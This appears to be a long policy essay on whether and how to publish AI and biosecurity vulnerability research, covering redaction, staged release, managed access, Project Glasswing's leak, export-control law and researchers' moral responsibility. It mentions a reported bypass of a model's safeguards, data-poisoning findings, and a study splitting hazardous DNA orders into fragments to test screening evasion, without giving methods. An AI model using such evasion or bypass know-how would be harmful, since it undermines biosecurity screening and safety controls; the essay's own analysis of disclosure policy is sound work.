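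Withholding the identity of a vulnerable model works best when there are many candidates. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* accompanies a database of 1,196 models. The institute removed the information about safeguards so that readers cannot use the database to find poorly protected models, but researchers with a legitimate interest can request that information. By contrast, describing the target as "a commercial model on classified American networks" hides very little, because the Pentagon has named its eight suppliers.

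Withholding the method probably harms science the most. If Wang and Rong had printed only their conclusion about the power grid, the alarm in Congress would have been much harder to answer. Leaving out code or data does less harm, though readers still cannot repeat the work. Heldt and colleagues withheld their targets, exploits and patches but released enough anonymised scores that readers can recompute the tables, though they cannot rerun the tests.

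### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists tried to publish in part before AI researchers did. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Those details would go separately to health officials and flu researchers who needed them.

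Someone would have had to decide who needed the omitted details, and the government had no system ready for that. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. At the end of March the board reversed itself after reviewing revised manuscripts, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

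The redaction never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. It would have come late in any case, since Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to either paper. The dispute led flu scientists to suspend such experiments in January 2012. They announced a 60-day pause but resumed about a year later.

### The staged release of GPT-2

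When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the model in a paper but withheld the full model's weights. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways to detect the model's output. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

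Others could learn from the paper roughly how to rebuild what OpenAI was withholding. The two Brown University students released their replica in August, so the restriction lost much of its effect after six months rather than nine. As with faked voices, there was also no fix to wait for. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, thought OpenAI was being "unreasonable", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. The lack of observed misuse is consistent with his view, but it would also be consistent with the delay having prevented misuse.

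### The flaw in DNA screening

A biosecurity study published in *Science* in October 2025 also combined delay with restricted access, but this time the researchers had a flaw to fix. Companies that make custom DNA for scientists check orders for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known hazards. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of these companies, explained on a Microsoft Research podcast that AI design tools weaken the link between sequence similarity and risk. A redesigned protein can have an unfamiliar sequence but still fold into much the same shape, and so perhaps do the same harm.

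In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop. Working only on computers, they used openly available tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of ricin, a plant toxin. Horvitz asked two large DNA producers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the sequences through their screening software, and the software missed them.

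Horvitz and Wittmann treated the flaw as a zero-day and quietly told a few trusted contacts, including some in government. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz recounts ten months of confidential work with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to find the weaknesses and write patches. The team delayed public disclosure until the patches were in wide use. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, described the repair effort in December 2024, ten months before the *Science* paper.

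The researchers tested four screening tools. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep the original protein's function. On average, the patched tools caught about 97% of these variants. Nobody had made the proteins, so their function was only predicted.

The team then looked for ways around its own repair. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether the patched software would still catch a hazardous gene if a customer ordered it in pieces. They cut 5,505 hazardous sequences into about 700,000 overlapping fragments, and did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences to count false alarms. They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient:

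MCC = (*tp* × *tn* − *fp* × *fn*) / √[(*tp* + *fp*)(*tp* + *fn*)(*tn* + *fp*)(*tn* + *fn*)]

Here *tp* is the number of hazards the tool flagged, *tn* the number of harmless sequences it passed, *fp* the number of false alarms and *fn* the number of hazards it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Two of the four tools performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes. The other two improved with newer versions. At that length, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

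The test somewhat favored the tools, because at least three of the four had already flagged its redesigned sequences when whole. Wittmann and colleagues also expect software that relies on similarity to become less effective as design tools improve. For now, they are somewhat reassured by a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the patched software.

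### Putting the sensitive part under managed access

Even with a repair, Horvitz's team had to decide what the *Science* paper should contain. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything made public so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The team chose managed access, in which a gatekeeper releases sensitive data or methods only to applicants it has checked. *Science* published the paper, and a non-profit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), took charge of the sensitive data and code.

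An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the critical software, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The rules allow the material to be declassified once the risk subsides, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the service indefinitely. The flu board had needed a similar arrangement in 2012, but as far as Horvitz knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed one before this.

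The arrangement protects less than it might appear to, because Horvitz and Wittmann built their system from open-source tools and a capable reader could probably build a similar one without applying to IBBIS. Refusing access delays that reader, but the patches presumably provide most of the protection.

The industry's small size and organisation also helped. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries, and Diggans chairs its board. Horvitz could therefore reach many of the people who needed the patch through a few contacts, and they had a reason to answer him. Intelligence agencies have no comparable consortium that a researcher could contact about a flaw in an image classifier.

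### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried delay on a much larger scale, with an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws. Carlini, who had joined the company, had changed his mind since GPT-2. After testing the model in March, he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet." On 7 April the company announced that only selected defenders would get Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software also got access. For many flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published only hashes of the details.

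Independent opinion was partly favourable, as in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The restriction seems to have failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on one unnamed person and on documents, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the announcement. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's retelling, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly carried out no attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the Cybersecurity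 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was still waiting for access.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the admitted companies probably had access. Small risks add up quickly in a group of that size. As a made-up example, suppose each of *n* people has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 5% for 50 people and 86% for 2,000. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the forum had done it.

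The project has a mixed record of gaining time for repairs. Anthropic reported on 22 May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Companies that owned the affected code could act quickly, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, were slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to them, and 75 of those had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

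Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and counted 202 fixed flaws in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By early November the number was 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is 0.57% of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had claimed by then, but most of those had not reached the ledger because people must check each one first. Of the 5,276 ledger entries Garrity counted as valid and unique, 4% had a recorded fix.

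The ledger probably understates the repairs. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, more than twice the ledger's figure. The ledger also seems to leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found. The data came from only 33 organisations. On any of these counts, people found flaws much faster than they repaired them.

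Delay is also risky when repairs lag so far behind. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were finding the same ones. A list of thousands of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to any state that stole it.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. By 11 June, however, it had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safety measures, to the public. The public had waited about two months for a model of this kind. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records took longer to fix a single flaw, with a median of roughly a hundred days.

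### When the bare fact is enough

Leaving out details achieves little if the adversary lacked only the knowledge that the attack works, as with the finding about 250 poisoned documents. An author can test for this by showing a trusted specialist the abstract alone and asking whether they would now try something they had previously dismissed. If so, cutting the appendix will not help much, and the author has to choose between delaying the whole paper and publishing it. Withholding details can protect users when attackers already assume the general finding. For example, attackers already assumed that every major operating system had undiscovered flaws, so Anthropic could announce that it had found thousands of them and still protect users by withholding the details.

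Readers can also reconstruct what an author omits, as the Brown students did. Someone who knows that a solution exists, and roughly what kind, can skip most of the dead ends, and AI agents that write code have made the remaining work easier. Omission may therefore gain months rather than years, and that time is useful only if someone uses it to fix the vulnerability. The same applies to a thesis embargo, which delays public access for a fixed time.

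### What readers have to take on trust

Partial publication makes mistakes harder to find. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 rediscovery study, complained that almost none of the flaws in Anthropic's May update had patches and that something in the data looked odd to him. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that Anthropic's refusal to release details left outsiders with "trust us". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic cited outside testers who had found that it was, but readers could not examine the undisclosed flaws for themselves.

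Even a limited record can help people outside Anthropic discover things they could not learn from the headline totals. Garrity used the ledger to find that, where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity's firm sells information about vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but others can check his arithmetic. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, could directly judge the reports sent to him. He had analysed 34 of the 45 he received by November, and 19 were not vulnerabilities.

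Managed access restores some of this scrutiny, because approved researchers can repeat the study. But if their results differ, the non-disclosure terms may prevent them from showing readers why. Authors who withhold material could reduce the problem by having an independent group rerun the work before publication, and by giving a date or condition for releasing it.

### Deciding who is admitted

Someone has to choose who sees the withheld part, and the choice affects both security and fairness. When Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. In October it replaced the scheme with three tiers. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows authorised attacks on systems. Anthropic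 and the US government together vet members of the top tier. Students do much of the academic research on AI security, but a doctoral student who has not yet reported a vulnerability would struggle to qualify for any tier.

People also disagree about how many should get restricted access. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* includes an argument for giving such tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious actors get them too. Lindner argued that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Project Glasswing's record gives some support to a middle position. Finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, so giving access to someone who can write and install patches is more useful than giving it to another person who can only search for flaws.

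The hardest part of restricting access to research on AI vulnerabilities in intelligence work is agreeing on a gatekeeper. A committee in Geneva can turn away anyone who might want to make a toxin because almost every government would approve, but governments would not agree on who may learn how to deceive another state's image classifier. A national agency that held the material would face the same conflict of interest as it does over software flaws, and a vendor would put its own customers first.

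## What governments can lawfully restrict

Researchers usually omit a method or delay a paper voluntarily. A government that fears a finding may not want to rely on that, and the US government has five legal instruments it can use. For most university research on AI vulnerabilities, none of them stops a researcher from publishing a paper. They mainly restrict the people, money, software and models involved.

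| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials, contractors and others who accept access to government secrets | Once an official classifies information that the government owns, produces or controls |
| Export control | Anyone in the United States, and some people abroad | Before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national inside the country |
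| Funding conditions | Universities and researchers who take the money | From the application until the grant ends |
| Review of writings | People who signed an agreement to gain access to secrets | Before they publish, often for life |
| Court order | The author or publisher whom the order names | From the judge's ruling until a court lifts it |

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produces it directly or through a contractor. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. So a doctoral student who finds a weakness in a public image classifier can publish it even if an agency secretly uses that classifier. If the agency has found the same weakness in its own tests, it can classify those results, but the student's thesis remains unclassified.

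Two statutes can restrict even privately funded work. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret, whoever produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. A student could receive such an order after trying to patent a way of detecting tampered model weights, but not for only writing a paper about it.

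### Why fundamental research stays open

Around 1980, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. The National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, which reported in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel found that a great deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that very little of it came from open scientific exchange. It thought nearly all university research should stay open. It also accepted that a small grey area might need limited restrictions short of classification, if the research met all four of these conditions:

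1. The technology is developing quickly, and little time separates the basic science from its use.
2. It has direct military applications, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that protect it equally well.

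If the Soviet Union is replaced with a present-day adversary, research on AI vulnerabilities often meets the first condition and sometimes the second and third. It nearly always fails the fourth, because researchers in many countries, including China, publish on the same attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a similar point when they ask whether an attacker would have the knowledge anyway. Even for research in the grey area, the Corson panel would have given the funding agency only 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript and let the university keep the right to publish.

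The Reagan administration adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189, which left no category between open and classified research. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq that quotes the directive, fundamental research is basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers in the field would normally publish and share widely. These results are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work, the agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money.

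Directive 189 is still in force, but it binds federal agencies rather than Congress, and it makes an exception for restrictions in statutes. A president could also withdraw it. Researchers get firmer protection from the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology with both civil and military uses. Section 734.7 excludes from the regulations any information that is publicly available without limits on its further spread, such as in an open library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also lets an author send a manuscript to co-authors, editors or conference organisers abroad for publication. Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

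US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees, but it covers many doctoral students in American computer science departments. Without the exclusion in Section 734.8, a supervisor might need a licence to discuss some results with their own students.

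The exclusion also seems to cover private warnings. GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that did well in Heldt and colleagues' attack tests, comes from a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. A researcher who is free to publish a flaw in that model and intends to do so should be able to tell the developer first without a licence.

### What a sponsor's veto costs

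Suppose a defence contractor pays a university laboratory to find ways to fool software that identifies vehicles in satellite images, and one of the doctoral students is an Indian citizen. The contract might let the contractor read each paper for 60 days to remove its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to file a patent. Section 734.8 allows both, so the exclusion still applies.

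If the contract lets the contractor forbid publication, the results lose the exclusion because the researchers are no longer free to publish them. The laboratory then has to check whether the results are on the control list. If they are, and the list requires a licence for India, a supervisor who explains them to the student without one has made an illegal export, even if both are in the same room. The exclusion applies again if the contractor later gives up its veto, but that presumably does not excuse an unlicensed export made before then.

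The regulation covers restrictions that researchers accept for commercial reasons as well as for national security, whether or not the sponsor is the government. Pentagon contracts commonly forbid releasing even unclassified information without approval, unless the contracting officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research. A laboratory that starts work without that determination may have accidentally accepted a veto over publication. Controlled source code supplied by a sponsor stays controlled regardless of the contract's publication terms.

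Losing the exclusion often has mild consequences for AI research, because most methods of attacking commercial models are not on the control list. Unlisted technology needs a licence only for embargoed countries and for certain users and purposes. The closest entry on the list covers technology for developing software that breaks into computers, and since 2022 it has not applied to vulnerability disclosure. Research on systems designed for military use falls under separate State Department rules, which have a narrower exclusion for university research.

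Researchers can also give up the exclusion without a sponsor. OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements for reports of the most serious jailbreaks. These agreements restrict what finders may publish, so a result reported under one is probably no longer fundamental research. The status of attack code that an author withholds is less clear, because the author is still free to publish it but can hardly claim to intend to. Releasing the code only to vetted applicants who promise not to pass it on does not count as publishing it either. A researcher may therefore need a licence to send attack code to one careful colleague abroad, but not to post it for everyone.

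### The cryptography disputes

Cryptography is the nearest precedent. Academics studied it openly while intelligence agencies secretly depended on it. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography papers at a symposium might break arms export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It lifted the order within months, after he and his university protested.

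The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a way to see papers before publication. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send the NSA a manuscript, the agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer had given a copy to the privacy campaigner John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. Voluntary review works only if everyone who has the manuscript cooperates. For AI research, another drawback is that it would show unpublished attacks to an agency that might want to use them rather than disclose them, a conflict the equities process exists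 to settle.

Daniel Bernstein brought the main legal challenge to export controls on cryptography. In 1992, as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper, source code and instructions for an encryption method called Snuffle. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that he could publish the paper but continued to control the code.

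A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code is speech. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It found that the licensing rules, by then run by the Commerce Department, were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that they stopped speech before it happened. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

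That ruling is no longer law, though people still cite it as if it were. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying officials, and the case went back to the trial court. The judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government indicated that it would not enforce the remaining rules against work like Bernstein's.

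The surviving precedent is *Junger v. Daley*. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in that case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the order concerned what the code did rather than what it expressed. A government that required a license to publish papers on AI vulnerabilities would therefore probably lose in court, but it would have a better chance of defending the same requirement for working attack code.

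### Court orders against publication

A judge can also forbid the publication of a particular work, but the Supreme Court has made such orders very hard to obtain. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

In *United States v. Progressive* (March 1979), trial judge Robert Warren stopped a monthly magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist without a security clearance who had worked out the bomb's main principles from public sources and interviews. The government based its legal claim on the mosaic effect, arguing that Morland had produced secret information by putting the pieces together. Warren reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, a graver risk than the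 damage to free speech from wrongly blocking it.

The order held for about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

Judge Robert Warren's 1979 order blocking The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb is a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on it. It also depended on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government ask a court to protect nuclear weapons data. The government has no comparable statute for weaknesses in AI, and few papers on fooling a classifier could support a claim of harm as great as that from nuclear weapons. Where courts have blocked university security research, a carmaker or a transit authority requested the order, not an intelligence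 agency.

### Authors who have held clearances

The government has much firmer control over people who agreed to prepublication review as a condition of access to secrets. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency. The government did not claim in its lawsuit that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Snepp had to hand over his profits because he had broken his agreement.

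Five former officials challenged the review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. Two were academics, Timothy Edgar, who taught at Brown University, and Richard Immerman, a historian at Temple University. The plaintiffs complained of vague standards and long delays, and Immerman objected that reviewers had cut material from public sources. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, upheld the system as reasonable under the *Snepp* decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

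These obligations can apply to a student who served in military intelligence or worked for an agency before graduate school. The exact duty depends on the agreement, but it normally covers only writing related to intelligence. A former image analyst who writes a thesis on fooling image classifiers would probably have to submit it for review. Co-authors who have never held a clearance have no such duty, but they would have to wait for the review or publish separately.

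### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the models, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

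Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The immediate cause seems to have been an AI vulnerability. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It called the finding narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and the government has not published its evidence.

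Officials responded to the reported weakness by restricting the model, and left the researchers who had found it free to publish. But the restriction may still discourage disclosure, because a developer that could suddenly lose its product has a new reason to conceal jailbreaks, and a researcher may hesitate to report a minor one to the government.

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China but had never sent one this broad. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown mainly objects that using a model over the internet had not previously counted as an export. In advisory opinions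 in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but his order applied to every foreigner in the world.

In a letter, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice procedures that the statute requires for new controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

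No court has settled the matter. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, in wording that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

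While the letter was in force, a foreign doctoral student in the United States could not lawfully have tested either model without a licence, even if Anthropic had kept it running for Americans. A similar problem could arise without such a letter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology, so a test for dangerous cyber or weapons knowledge could release controlled information to the person running it. The fundamental research exclusion may not cover those answers, because a careful researcher would not intend to publish them.

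Commerce has since removed the entry for the weights of advanced AI models from its control list, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It did so through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November that formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had never enforced. The new rule addresses remote access to computing power by requiring licences for chips that go to certain foreign data centres. It does not depend on treating the access itself as an export, so the theory behind the June letter remains untested.

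### Other US measures of 2026

A week before the letter, President Trump had signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It instructs agencies to adopt commercial AI faster, protect it better and invest in research on its reliability. It also tells them to work with willing companies on joint security tests and to develop standard methods for testing AI at the appropriate classification level. None of its published provisions restricts what outside researchers may publish. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could direct agencies but could hardly bind a student who is not allowed to read it. It could affect academics indirectly through a planned reserve of AI experts from outside government, because those who joined and received access to secrets would probably have to accept review of their later writing.

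The other measures mostly concern research partners. On 8 July the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, announced a planned ban in its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Researchers would not be allowed to use NSF money to work with institutions on US restricted-party lists, or with those institutions' employees. Senior staff on a grant could not hold a post at a listed institution or take research support from one. NSF had previously decided such cases one at a time (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). Universities and senior researchers would have to certify compliance, and a false certification could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance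 Risks*.

NSF meant to introduce the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, but it was still a proposal in early December. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that by then NSF had dropped some of its most controversial plans and research organisations were pressing for more changes. In May, the White House budget office had proposed a broader rule that would bar funded collaboration with whole countries of concern, including China, according to *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*, an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times that relayed a report in *Science*.

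On 17 August, the Department of War told 30 universities to audit their links with foreign institutions of concern and report by the end of the month. The universities had to assess how far those links had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end problematic partnerships to remain eligible for federal research money. According to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report*, one focus of the audits was a list of 130 institutions, most of them in China. Congress had already barred the department from funding universities for fundamental research with any institution on that list, subject to waivers. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

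| Measure | What it restricts | Direct limit on publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter, 12–30 June | Foreign nationals' access to two models | No |
| NSPM-11, June | How agencies buy, test and secure AI | None in the published text |
| NSF ban, still a proposal in December | Partners and outside posts on funded projects | No |
| War Department audits, August | Foreign partners of 30 universities | No |
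| Commerce chip rule, November | Sales of advanced chips | No |

Rules about partners can still affect who writes a paper. In February two congressional committee chairmen complained about a Stanford professor's work with a listed Chinese laboratory, citing in part a count of joint publications. Of about 58 papers that acknowledged Department of Energy support, 31 were with that laboratory, according to the same legal briefing on Mondaq that quotes Directive 189. If co-authorship can serve as evidence of a forbidden partnership, American researchers may avoid writing with Chinese colleagues who know the same attacks, even when they could lawfully publish the result alone.

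### Britain, the European Union and Australia

British and EU export controls exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning work that seeks knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical aim. The American exclusion also covers applied research, but it applies only if the researchers are free to publish. A study of how to deceive an image classifier usually has a practical aim, so it fits the American exclusion more easily. Britain and the EU have no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, but Britain vets many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects before they arrive.

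Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper tested the European exemption. The Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence before he could send the final manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His institution challenged the requirement, and in 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open. Unlike bird flu viruses, most attacks on AI are not on the EU's control list, so few AI papers are likely to need such a licence.

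Australia tightened its controls in 2024 with a rule much like the American one on deemed exports. The rule exempts citizens of many friendly countries and fundamental research, both basic and applied. Under the Australian definition, researchers lose the research exemption if they accept limits on disclosure for reasons of security or defence. They would apparently keep it if they accepted a sponsor's purely commercial veto, though in the United States they would lose it. Australian law also regulates publication. An author needs approval to publish controlled military technology, though usually not technology with both civil and military uses. A paper on a weakness in commercial image software should therefore need no permission, but one with technical details of a military targeting system might.

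## How far researchers are responsible for misuse

The law leaves most researchers free to publish weaknesses in AI, so whether they share the blame when someone exploits one is mainly a moral question. The case for holding them responsible has three premises:

1. The researcher could foresee the misuse.
2. The publication contributed to it.
3. The researcher could have published in a less harmful way at a reasonable cost.

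If all three premises are true, the researcher shares some of the blame, although most of it belongs to the attacker. The premises can also be true to different degrees. Someone who posts working code for attacking a widely used product is more to blame than someone whose theorem later helps an attacker a little.

### Foreseeing the misuse

Some scientists have held that they may decide what to study and publish without morally assessing how others will use it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view "scientific isolationism" and quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists building the first atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

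Douglas compares scientific knowledge with other tools. Most people expect an arms manufacturer to consider who might misuse its weapons, and expect much the same of a company whose cleaning products can also be used to make illegal drugs. Anyone who wants to exempt scientists therefore has to explain why knowledge is different. The best explanation Douglas finds is a division of moral labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and others control its use. He argues that even this justifies only a very weak form of isolationism, with little relevance to dual-use research.

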